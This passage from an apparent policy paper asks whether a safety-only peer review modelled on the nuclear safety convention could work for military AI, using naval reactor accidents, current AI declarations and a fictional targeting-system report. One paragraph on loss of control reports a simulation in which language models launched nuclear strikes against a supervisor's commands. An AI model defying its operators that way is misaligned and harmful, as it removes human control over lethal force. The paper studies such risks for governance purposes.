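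The Navy sometimes has to satisfy foreign governments as well. In August 2008 the United States told Japan that the submarine *Houston* had been leaking tiny amounts of radioactivity, possibly for two years, during which it had visited Japanese ports. Japan has no right to examine the reactor, but it monitors the water in those ports and could make visits difficult. Because the United States needs Japan's harbours, the Navy has a reason to report faults it might otherwise keep to itself.

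Britain divides the regulation of military nuclear safety between two bodies. The civil regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, licenses sites such as Aldermaston, where the country makes its warheads, and the submarine dockyard at Devonport. It can serve legal notices on the companies there and prosecute them. In 2012 it served one over corroded steelwork in a building at Aldermaston used for handling enriched uranium. It does not regulate the design of warheads or submarine reactors, which is the job of the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence.

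For about a decade the ministry published the defence regulator's annual reports, which repeatedly warned of a shortage of nuclear specialists. Switzerland's reviewers set a similar Challenge in 2023. The ministry stopped publishing the reports in 2017, citing national security. A shortage of specialists is embarrassing, and a rival may learn something from it about the readiness of the submarine fleet, but it is not a design secret. In November 2025 a government-commissioned review led by the economist John Fingleton recommended merging the defence regulator into the civil one. The merger might make defence regulation more independent of the ministry, but it would not by itself make the reports public.

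In January 2012, instruments at Dounreay in Scotland detected low levels of radioactivity in the cooling water of a reactor that the Royal Navy used to test submarine fuel. The Ministry of Defence told its own regulator and, some months later, Scotland's environment agency. It did not tell Parliament until March 2014, when it had to explain why it would spend about £120 million on refuelling the submarine *Vanguard*. National oversight apparently worked as intended, but the public and any foreign government that relied on published reports would have known nothing about the fault for two years.

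France's defence nuclear safety authority, ASND, answers to the ministers responsible for defence and energy. It covers naval reactors, weapons and sites the state classes as secret. When France merged its civil regulator with its nuclear research institute to form ASNR in January 2025, it kept defence installations out of the new authority and moved the institute's defence experts to the armed forces ministry. The reform therefore further separated civil and defence oversight.

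Australia has no nuclear weapons, but it plans to operate nuclear-powered submarines under its AUKUS partnership with the United States and Britain. Its new naval nuclear safety regulator began work in November 2025. The regulator is separate from the navy but part of the defence portfolio, while a different agency oversees Australia's civil nuclear research. Australia chose a separate regulator for military reactors even though it could design its system from scratch. Governments commonly make a similar choice in AI law by exempting military systems from the civil rules.

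### Three accidents in the Russian fleet and missile programme

On 10 August 1985 workers were refuelling the Soviet submarine K-431 at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok. As a crane lifted the reactor lid, the control rods apparently came up with it. An uncontrolled chain reaction followed, and the explosion killed ten men and threw the fresh fuel out of the reactor. Roughly 290 people received raised doses of radiation.

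The Soviet government did not tell the IAEA or its neighbours, and at the time no treaty required it to. Foreign monitors did not expose the accident, whereas Swedish monitors exposed Chernobyl eight months later. The fuel was new and had built up little long-lived radioactivity, and most of the fallout landed within a few kilometres. Outsiders learned the details in the early 1990s, when Russian journalists and scientists could write about them.

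Secrecy may also have deprived the Soviet navy of a chance to learn. Another submarine, K-11, had a similar accident at Severodvinsk in 1965 while workers were lifting a reactor lid, so the navy had known for twenty years that this operation could start a chain reaction. Foreign reviewers might have asked what the navy had changed since then, though a competent national regulator could have asked the same question.

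The *Kursk* sank in the Barents Sea on 12 August 2000 with 118 men on board. Norwegian seismic stations recorded two explosions about two minutes apart, the second far larger than the first. Norway had built its seismic network largely to detect nuclear tests, as Sweden had built the air samplers that helped trace Chernobyl. The Russian navy announced the accident on 14 August. It dated the sinking a day late, said that the submarine had technical problems, and gave the impression that rescuers were in contact with the crew. For months afterward, officials suggested that a foreign submarine had collided with the *Kursk*. In 2002 the official inquiry blamed a leak of torpedo fuel.

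Russia correctly said from the start that the reactors had shut down and were not leaking, and Norwegian experts who took samples at the wreck found no sign of a release. The notification convention probably did not require Russia to report the sinking, because Article 1 applies only to an actual or likely release that could matter abroad. But Norway had heard so many false statements about the cause of the sinking that it could not rely on Russia's word about radiation and had to take its own samples. It could do so only because Russia had asked for foreign divers.

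The explosion of 8 August 2019 happened in the White Sea, near the Nyonoksa missile test site. The defence ministry announced the same day that a liquid-fuelled engine had exploded, that two people had died and that radiation levels were normal. But the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported on its website that radiation had briefly risen, then deleted the notice. Two days later the state nuclear company, Rosatom, admitted that five of its employees had died while working on a system with an "isotope power source".

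Better evidence came from organisations with other duties. On 13 August the Russian weather service reported that radiation in Severodvinsk had briefly reached 4 to 16 times its normal level. Later that month it named the isotopes it had found, including short-lived strontium and barium, which pointed to a working reactor rather than an isotope battery. The international organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests also detected the explosion, but within days several of its stations in Russia stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said sending the data was voluntary. In October an American official told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

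Doctors in Arkhangelsk told reporters that nobody had warned them the injured men they treated were contaminated. A government that withholds such a fact from its own hospital is unlikely to disclose it in a report to rivals. Russia kept developing the missile and announced a successful long-range flight in October 2025.

| Accident | First official account | How outsiders learned more |
|---|---|---|
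| Chazhma Bay, 1985 | None abroad at the time | Russian press and scientists, in the early 1990s |
| *Kursk*, 2000 | After two days, with a false date and a misleading account of the crew | Norwegian seismic stations, foreign divers, and the Russian inquiry |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | The same day, with no mention of anything nuclear | City and weather-service readings, test-ban monitors, American intelligence |

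With each accident, the first announcement came sooner but was no more reliable. All three accidents happened in one country, and they are famous partly because of the secrecy. Accidents that governments reported promptly and correctly attract less attention. Other countries have also withheld facts about military accidents. After an American bomber broke up over Palomares, Spain, in January 1966, the United States took about six weeks to admit publicly that it had lost a hydrogen bomb.

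### Secrecy, habit and the case for national oversight

The United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and India all submit their nuclear power plants to peer review but exclude their naval reactors. Naval reactors put these states' own sailors and ports at risk, so the states have an interest in avoiding accidents at both kinds of reactor. That interest may lead states to accept review only where it would not expose secrets.

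The 1994 negotiations support that conclusion only in part. The negotiators were in a hurry, they worried most about old Soviet-designed power reactors, and they left out some civil plants as well. Secrecy does not easily explain the American objection to Finland's declaration, because a promise to follow general principles would have revealed nothing. The later agreements are stronger evidence. In 1997 states accepted review of civil waste but exempted the same kind of waste in military programs, and a few years later they declined peer review of physical protection even at civil plants.

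Militaries may also have a weaker interest in avoiding accidents than civil operators do. A power company that has an accident loses its plant and perhaps its industry, whereas a navy may accept a higher risk because it fears losing a war more. The Nyonoksa accident fits this explanation because it involved a reactor designed to fly, which no civil regulator would license.

The American naval programme and the board's work at Los Alamos support a more hopeful conclusion, that national oversight can protect people without foreign reviewers. The closure of the N Reactor at Hanford, a graphite-moderated plutonium producer, also supports it. Chernobyl led the Energy Department to re-examine the plant, and the department shut it down in January 1987 without waiting for another government to raise questions.

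But the Soviet navy also had national oversight, which failed to prevent two very similar refuelling accidents. The United States differs in having many domestic institutions with their own interest in finding faults, including Congress, its auditors, the courts and the press. A state without them cannot get the same result by calling an office in its defence ministry a regulator. Even good national oversight does not automatically reassure other countries. The British ministry's handling of the Dounreay reactor may have been safe, but a foreign government had no way of knowing.

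The parties never tried peer review of military reactors under this convention, so the exclusion is not evidence that it would have failed. There are no military reports to compare with accidents, as investigators did with Japan's reports. Limited cooperation has worked elsewhere. Britain and the United States have exchanged naval reactor technology since 1958, though as close allies. In 2003 Norway, Russia, Britain and the United States made an agreement on Arctic military environmental cooperation, which the Nuclear Energy Agency recorded in its bulletin that December. Projects under the agreement dealt largely with dismantling old Russian submarines and handling their waste.

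Those submarines had been built to fight an alliance that included Norway, Britain and the United States. Russia still let engineers from these countries help because it needed the money and the retired vessels held few current secrets. Working submarines would have been a much harder test. The declaration Finland proposed to the parties in 1994 would have been an easier one. If each party had made it, other states could at least have asked a navy which of the principles it followed, and learned from the answer how much it was willing to discuss.

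## What a safety-only review of military AI would contain

Governments have already made a promise about military AI much like the one Finland proposed for military reactors. In February 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a voluntary text in which states pledge to test their military AI rigorously, train the people who use it, and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed it by that November, and the State Department's list reached 58 a year later.

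The endorsing states also agreed to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out these measures. This is the closest thing military AI has to a duty to submit a national report. But the declaration sets no date for releasing the information and assigns nobody to collect it or ask questions about it.

### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month. Each summit has produced a non-binding text that states may endorse.

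| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Support for the third text grew slowly. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 states attending signed at the close, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now has 45 names. France, Britain and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list.

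The A Coruña text does not limit what a state may build, so a fear of limits does not easily explain why the two largest military powers stayed out. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays a Beijing Daily reporter's account that several strategic considerations lay behind the American refusal to sign binding rules on military AI, although the A Coruña text was not binding. RSIS points to Washington's worsening relations with Beijing and Europe. If that is right, a better text might not have persuaded the United States and China to join.

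The UN General Assembly has adopted two resolutions on military AI, 79/239 in 2024 and 80/58 in 2025, which were sponsored by the founders of the summits and are also not binding on states. In the second, states reaffirmed that international law applies to military AI from before its design until its retirement, and called for three days of informal talks, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. The nuclear-armed states were less supportive of a third resolution, 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and all of them voted against it or abstained.

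In separate talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, many participants want restraint as well as safety. By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Later that month the Washington Post reported that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards from the draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). In November the United States still opposed binding rules and backed voluntary guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). A scheme that reviewed safety without imposing limits would be closer to the American position than the treaty most of those states want is.

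### The American directive

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) traces to November 2012. The January 2023 version, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires realistic testing and a design that lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive that approval for urgent military need, and some operator-supervised air defences are exempt, so the battery in the earlier example might never need it.

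The directive concerns safety and control rather than restraint. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* explains. A week later Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to ask the defence secretary how the department would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement (Gallego 2026).

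Congress was meanwhile considering writing parts of the directive into law. The draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June would make the existing review a legal requirement and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents and details of its safety testing to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The previous year's defence act had already required the department to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI.

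An American national report could therefore describe a good deal of machinery. None of it was designed to inform other governments.

### Where the civil rules stop

The more demanding AI rules exclude the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, but Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Like the nuclear convention, the Act bases this exclusion on a system's purpose rather than its danger. A company that sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a police force has to comply only for the police version. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly because public international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. That law regulates in detail whom an army may attack, but it does not require any state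 to report on how it tests its software.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes defence even more directly. Article 3(4) provides that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The treaty requires parties to report periodically on what they do to carry it out, a duty that governments accepted for civil AI but declined for defence.

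*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes a certification scheme that would have been the most natural model, but its title and abstract limit it to civilian AI. An international organisation would certify whole countries, instead of companies or products, for the quality of their AI oversight, and states would refuse to import goods made with AI from a country without a certificate. The restriction to civilian AI is understandable, since an import ban would be a weak threat against an army that does not sell its targeting software abroad. A military scheme would have to work without import bans, the proposal's main means of enforcement.

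### Translating the nuclear duties

Irma Argüello, who heads a nuclear policy foundation in Argentina, took up the comparison at the Geneva talks. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) proposes military equivalents for a range of nuclear practices. The equivalent of peer review would be voluntary exercises and exchanges about testing, legal review and incident reporting, starting with non-sensitive subjects. Argüello draws on safeguards and security as well as safety, and does not mention the 1994 convention or its record.

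A review based on the convention would first have to define what it covers. Reactors are large and easy to count, but one program may run in a hundred headquarters, and its owner may describe it as a planning aid. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon. The 2023 American directive treats weapons that only engage targets chosen by an operator as semi-autonomous and exempts them from senior approval. A safety review with the same boundary would miss many programs that recommend targets to a person, though a wrong recommendation can kill as many people as an autonomous weapon's mistake.

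If the parties agreed on a broad definition, the main duties would translate roughly as follows.

| Nuclear duty | Military AI equivalent | What a state could disclose | What it would withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety authority | A body outside the programme and the units that use the system | Its legal powers and budget, who appoints its head, whether it has ever refused approval | Its case files and the names of the systems it refused |
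| Assessment before operation and after changes | Tests before deployment and after a significant change in software, data or use | Who sets the tests, and which changes require new ones | Test conditions, scores and known weaknesses |
| Operating limits | The conditions in which tests have shown the system to be safe enough | That limits exist, who can waive them, and whether the software enforces them | Most of the limits themselves |
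| Human factors | Training, workload and time to check an output | Course content, examinations, rules on fatigue | Crew numbers and the pace of operations |
| Incident reporting | A log of failures and near misses | Categories, deadlines, who investigates, general lessons | Places, circumstances and usually totals |
| Emergency plans | Procedures to halt a system and warn a state it may have harmed | Contact points and who can order a halt | How the unit fights while the system is off |
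| National report | A regular account of the measures above | Institutions, rules and changes since the last report | A full list of systems in service |
| Written questions | Questions from other parties before a closed meeting | Clarifications, legal texts, examples from retired systems | Anything its secrecy law covers |

States that endorsed the A Coruña summit text (REAIM, 2026) have accepted mild versions of several of these duties. The text invites them to train operators before a system enters service, promote robust testing tied to defined uses, and keep mechanisms for reporting incidents. It asks them only to "consider" risk assessments and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It encourages a national focal point within the relevant departments, such as a chief responsible AI officer, instead of a separate authority. Such an officer can coordinate policy, but the convention's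 Article 8 would require someone who does not answer to the people trying to deploy the system quickly.

Governments are used to discussing the material in the third column. At five regional meetings in 2025, they shared national strategies and described good practices in procurement and legal review. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) summarises these meetings for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNIDIR has since published guidance on writing such strategies, Lopez Conte's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026). A first round of national reports could probably draw on documents that many ministries already have.

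The report should include the safety authority's budget because it is hard to misrepresent and easy to compare across reports. The Senate bill would give the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions, yet the department's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funds by two thirds, as the Arms Control Association notes. A foreign reviewer who saw both facts could ask whether the office would have enough money to do the job.

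The nuclear treaty's requirement to reassess safety after changes is harder to apply to military AI. Engineers modify a reactor slowly, so a regulator can examine each important change. A supplier may update a targeting program every few weeks, and an update that makes it better at recognising tanks can make it worse at recognising ambulances. If every update needs a full test, the army will fall behind or ignore the rule. If only "significant" changes need one, the safeguard depends on who decides which changes are significant. A useful national report would identify that person and give the criteria.

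Many armies will not control the updates to their AI systems. Argüello expects most states to buy or license military AI and urges them to examine who can update it remotely, who can see its data and whether the buyer has a right to audit it. A buyer without that right could write a sincere report about software it does not understand. The convention assumes that a regulator can demand whatever information it needs from the operator, but an army that buys its AI might not have that information.

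Operating limits raise a related problem, because suppliers and armies may disagree about them. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department now requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Lawfulness is a different standard from safety. Using a program against a legitimate target in heavy snow may be lawful even if nobody has tested the program in snow. A safety report would need to show that someone in government sets safety limits when the supplier no longer can.

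Incident logs would also be less complete than at a power plant. A stuck valve leaves evidence in the control room, but when a program labels a farm lorry as a rocket launcher, the evidence is mostly where the shell lands, which may be behind enemy lines. The log will contain the mistakes an officer caught beforehand and the few that someone investigated afterwards, and the worst ones may be missing even if everyone involved is honest.

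The convention's duty to consult neighbouring states before building a nuclear plant has no good counterpart for military AI, because software has no site. A state could tell its neighbours before deploying an autonomous system near their border, but that would give them advance notice of a military operation.

### A short report on a targeting system

Suppose a fictional state, Norvia, belongs to such a scheme. Its army uses a program that searches drone video and intercepted radio signals and gives artillery officers a ranked list of likely targets. Norvia's national report might contain this passage.

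> The army uses a system that recommends targets to officers, who approve or reject each one. The Defence Safety Authority tested the system before deployment and must test it again after any significant change. The Authority reports to parliament and has refused approval once. The army may use the system only in conditions that the tests covered. Officers take a two-week course and an examination every year. Units must report failures within 72 hours, and the Authority sorts them into five categories. The army suspended the system once during the reporting period, for eleven days. Information on performance and deployment is secret under national law.

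This is better than much of what governments now publish about such systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials confirmed in 2023 that they had begun putting weapons through the directive's senior review, but would not discuss particular ones. Four years earlier, a spokesperson had readily said that no weapon had yet needed the review. A government can report that no weapon has needed review without revealing anything about its arsenal, and it tends to become more guarded once some have.

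The other parties then send their questions. One of them, sharing Senator Gallego's worry about the American directive, asks whether a commander can put an update into service before the Authority has tested it. Norvia replies that the chief of defence may allow this for up to 30 days if the need is urgent, that he must inform the Authority in writing, and that he has allowed it twice. Norvia had written in its report that the Authority "must" test the system after a significant change, so a reader could not have guessed that this exception existed. The reviewers now know who can overrule the Authority and for how long, but not whether the two untested updates made the system worse.

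Another party asks for the five categories and the number of incidents in each. Norvia lists the categories as wrong identification, outdated information, use outside the approved conditions, approval without the required checks, and interference with the data. It declines to give the numbers because they would reveal how heavily the army relies on the system. It adds that the rate of wrong identifications per thousand recommendations fell by a third.

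The categories are useful. The fourth shows that Norvia looks for officers who approve recommendations without thinking, a common worry about such systems, and a state that records only technical faults might copy the idea. The one-third decline is much less useful because the starting number is unknown, and the rate may have fallen because units had stopped checking what they hit.

The last question is who ordered the suspension and what had to happen before the system could return to service. Norvia answers that the Authority ordered it after an update made the program less reliable at recognising one class of vehicle. The supplier corrected the fault, and the Authority repeated the original tests, including those on vehicles the update was not meant to affect, before lifting the order. Norvia does not identify the class of vehicle.

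Of the three answers, this one would probably do the most for safety elsewhere. Other armies would learn that an update can damage something that used to work, and that tests of an update should include tasks the system could already do. Those with the same supplier could ask whether their version had the same fault. The answer would also show that Norvia's Authority can stop a system the army wants to use, which is much stronger evidence of independence than an organisation chart. An enemy would learn little from the answer unless it named the type of vehicle.

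Norvia's reviewers have done well by the standards of the nuclear convention. They have found an exception to the testing rule, a way of classifying failures, and a working procedure for suspension. They could set Norvia a Challenge to limit the use of untested updates and ask about it at the next meeting. But they could not estimate how often the program is wrong. They do not know whether it produces ten recommendations a day or ten thousand, or whether Norvia bought it to defend its border or to prepare an invasion. If they asked about any of these, Norvia would refuse to answer under its secrecy law, and, as under Article 27 of the convention, they could infer nothing from the refusal.

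### Perfect reports and larger arsenals

The missing information about scale matters because the harm from a system depends on both how often it fails and how much an army uses it. Suppose 2 percent of the program's recommendations are wrong and officers catch three quarters of the wrong ones. If it produces 200 recommendations a day, four are wrong and officers approve one of them. Norvia then improves the program so that only 1 percent are wrong, and expands its use to 20,000 recommendations a day. Now 200 are wrong and officers approve 50, assuming they still catch three quarters of the errors with a hundred times as many recommendations to check.

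The program has become twice as reliable, but the army wrongly approves fifty times as many targets. Norvia could truthfully report the improvement, receive an Area of Good Performance for it, and expand the program again. Its report would be accurate whether the program made 200 recommendations a day, 20,000 or two million.

The Pentagon is already planning for expansion on this scale. It plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by October 2027. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a safety-only review, the command could field any number of drones, provided it tested them and trained their crews. Reviewers could at most ask whether the testing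 office was growing as fast as the fleet.

Supporters can reasonably call the omission of arsenal limits a merit. Armies will acquire these systems with or without a treaty, and for an arsenal of a given size, tested systems are better than untested ones. Officials who test software can talk much more freely with their foreign counterparts if their answers can't be used to limit the fleet. States can negotiate limits separately, as they do for nuclear weapons. If one treaty covered both subjects, disputes over limits would probably delay the safety work for years.

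Supporters also argue that a treaty without limits will attract the states that matter most. The nuclear convention did attract them, but the United States and China declined the A Coruña summit's text, even though it was voluntary, limited no weapons and let states withhold whatever they considered secret. Leaving out limits may be necessary to bring these states in, but at A Coruña it was not enough.

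Critics object to a review that covers only accidents. Almost everything a reactor's neighbours fear from it is a malfunction, but a targeting program helps to kill people when it works as intended, and neighbouring states may fear that more than a malfunction. A state could keep a spotless safety record while building the means to attack them. RSIS makes a similar complaint about the summits. It thinks their texts need to lead to concrete guardrails because states would otherwise pursue strategic advantage without constraint.

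A good review could even encourage a state to expand its military AI. A minister who can tell parliament that foreign experts have examined the army's safeguards will find it easier to buy more of the system, and commanders will trust it with more tasks. Rivals would respond with larger forces of their own, and the resulting haste would put pressure on the testing the review was supposed to protect. None of this is certain, since a review that exposed a weak testing office might equally slow a purchase. But when supporters compare tested and untested arsenals "of the same size", they assume that the review doesn't affect the size, and they have no evidence for that.

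The nuclear convention is open to the same criticism in principle, because a country that doubles its number of reactors may double its risk of an accident while reporting faithfully on each of them. But national reports list the reactors, so a worried neighbour can multiply their number by its own estimate of the danger from each. Norvia's neighbours cannot do this for its targeting program, because they do not know how many recommendations it makes. Norvia could report the number in broad bands, such as under a thousand a day or over ten thousand, without accepting any limit. Few armies at war, or expecting one, would agree to publish even that.

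## Whether the conditions for honest reporting hold for military AI

Norvia might still be frank about its program's failures while hiding how much it uses the program. According to the disclosure model, it has reason to be frank when an accident would harm it badly, foreign advice would help prevent one, and outsiders would probably discover what it hid. It has reason to keep quiet when an enemy could exploit what it disclosed. People who want rival armed forces to cooperate on AI safety tend to stress the harm accidents would do, while sceptics stress how hard it is for outsiders to inspect software.

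Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, made the advocates' basic argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that deterrence cannot prevent accidents, and that other countries soon copy a leading power's technology, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety. Their accidents can then affect the leading power. Danzig therefore wanted the United States to help its opponents control what they build, partly through agreed reporting systems. He was also writing about pathogens and computer viruses, which cross borders by themselves, whereas a faulty targeting program may harm only people in the place where an army uses it.

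### Who an accident hurts

When a program mistakes a farm lorry for a rocket launcher, the people in the lorry bear nearly all the harm, and the army loses only a shell. An army has a much stronger interest in avoiding accidents when the victims are on its own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. An army that does this loses aircraft, crews and the confidence of its allies. Armies can therefore be expected to report friendly fire more fully than the deaths of foreign civilians.

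Unintended escalation endangers both sides. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan. India called it an accident, and nobody was hurt. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie 2023) recalls fears that Pakistan might respond in kind, and warns that AI in targeting and early warning could make such close calls more common. A government in India's position wants its neighbour to believe that the launch was an accident. A history of candid reports might help, because a neighbour that already knows how a system can fail has less reason to suspect an attack. But national reports appear only every few years, too seldom to explain a new accident during a crisis that may pass or turn into a war within hours.

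Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and Paul Scharre proposed faster remedies in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). These were confidence-building measures, steps such as notification and monitoring that make an accidental war less likely. Their main precedents come from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies and provided for regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft.

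Loss of control means that operators can no longer stop or correct a system. It can happen in ordinary ways, as when a drone beyond radio range cannot receive an order to stop after its government agrees to a ceasefire. It could also happen when a model acts against its orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment on 12 language models in simulated settings, in which models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. Those models are well out of date, and a simulated crisis differs from a real one. Still, a failure of this kind would alarm the army that owned the system at least as much as its enemies.

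Rival governments have sometimes acknowledged this danger together. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States and China were among more than 20 countries that recognised risks from unintentional misalignment, in which an advanced AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, at a British summit in 2023. A Chinese officer, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, had gone further in a February 2020 article, advocating confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI. Horowitz and Scharre took his article as a sign that at least part of the Chinese military was interested.

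A declaration and an article commit their authors to little, and both came before the two governments turned down the A Coruña text. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed contrast the lack of agreement about AI's risks with the world's reaction to Hiroshima. Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence in 2023 that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and they worried that such fears distracted people from harms already under way. Governments may all want to avoid accidents but disagree about what counts as one. If so, one would report on runaway models and another on bias in image recognition, and neither could learn much from the other's reports.

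Armed forces also weigh the risk of accidents against the risk of falling behind their rivals. CNAS argues that they tend to put safety second when the two conflict, partly because accidents are routine in military life, even in training. Each side may then cut its testing short because it expects the other to do so. In the same report, CNAS rightly notes that armed forces have strong bureaucratic reasons to want weapons that work, but a weapon can work well enough to win a battle and still misidentify airliners.

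States' interest in avoiding accidents will vary. In 2026 Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries should be less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear operations if they are confident their forces would survive a first strike. If he is right, the governments most tempted to automate are those that fear a disarming attack. They would also be the least likely to report a fault in the system they rely on to prevent such an attack.

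### What outsiders would notice

A burning reactor releases material that neighbours can collect, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. Software releases nothing, but some of its mistakes leave wreckage.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner just after takeoff from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied it for three days, then admitted it after Western governments had cited intelligence and a video of the missile had spread. Iranian investigators later blamed the crew for failing to realign its radar after moving. That may well be true, but outsiders could establish only that a missile had hit the aircraft, and they depended largely on the Iranian government to learn why. If the software in an air-defence battery labelled an airliner as a missile, a government could blame the operator who pressed the button, and foreigners would find it hard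 to prove otherwise.

| Failure | Who bears the harm | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target on the battlefield | People near the target | The damage, but seldom the reason for it |
| Own aircraft or an airliner shot down | Crews, passengers, allies | The wreck, but not the cause |
| Unintended escalation | Both states | The act, but not whether anyone intended it |
| Loss of control | The owner first, then anyone within reach | Nothing, unless the system acts outside its owner's networks or territory |
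| Near miss | Nobody | Nothing |

Near misses would be the most useful entries in a national report, because an army can learn from them before anyone dies, but they are also the easiest to leave out.

Arms control inspectors usually have something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can reveal in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to understand what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these researchers' methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A commentary in Lawfare concludes that it is easier to lie about a technology that gives little sign of planned wrongdoing, and easier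 still if there are no agreed rules.

Horowitz and Scharre partly answer this problem by noting that outsiders can observe how a system behaves even when they cannot read its code. A foreign navy can see whether an autonomous ship keeps its distance. Rules about conduct at sea or in the air would therefore be easier to monitor than promises about testing. Such rules might still not be enough, since the United States and China signed agreements of this kind in 1998 and 2014 and their ships and aircraft continued to have incidents.

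Self-reporting has failed before where outsiders had little to observe. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues recount how the Soviet Union, though a member, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. That treaty bans weapons, so its members had more reason to lie than the members of a safety-only scheme would. But the Soviet government also hid the cause of an accident. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge a military cause until 1992. The Soviet government could hardly have described the accident truthfully without admitting what the facility was for. A government whose secret AI system failed would face the same difficulty even if no treaty banned the system.

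### Standards to report against

Reviewers under the nuclear convention can ask why a country departs from the IAEA's safety standards. Military AI has no set of safety standards as complete. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, observes that states have not even agreed on a definition of AI.

Wallin and Reddie are more hopeful because civilian engineers have already started work on standards. A joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, writes standards for assessing machine learning and the quality of its data. Similar neural networks do very different jobs, so engineers can often adapt a test from one field to another. A method developed for medical devices, for example, may help an army check a program that analyses intelligence. A state could therefore report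 without waiting for a military standard, by saying which civilian standards it applies and where it departs from them.

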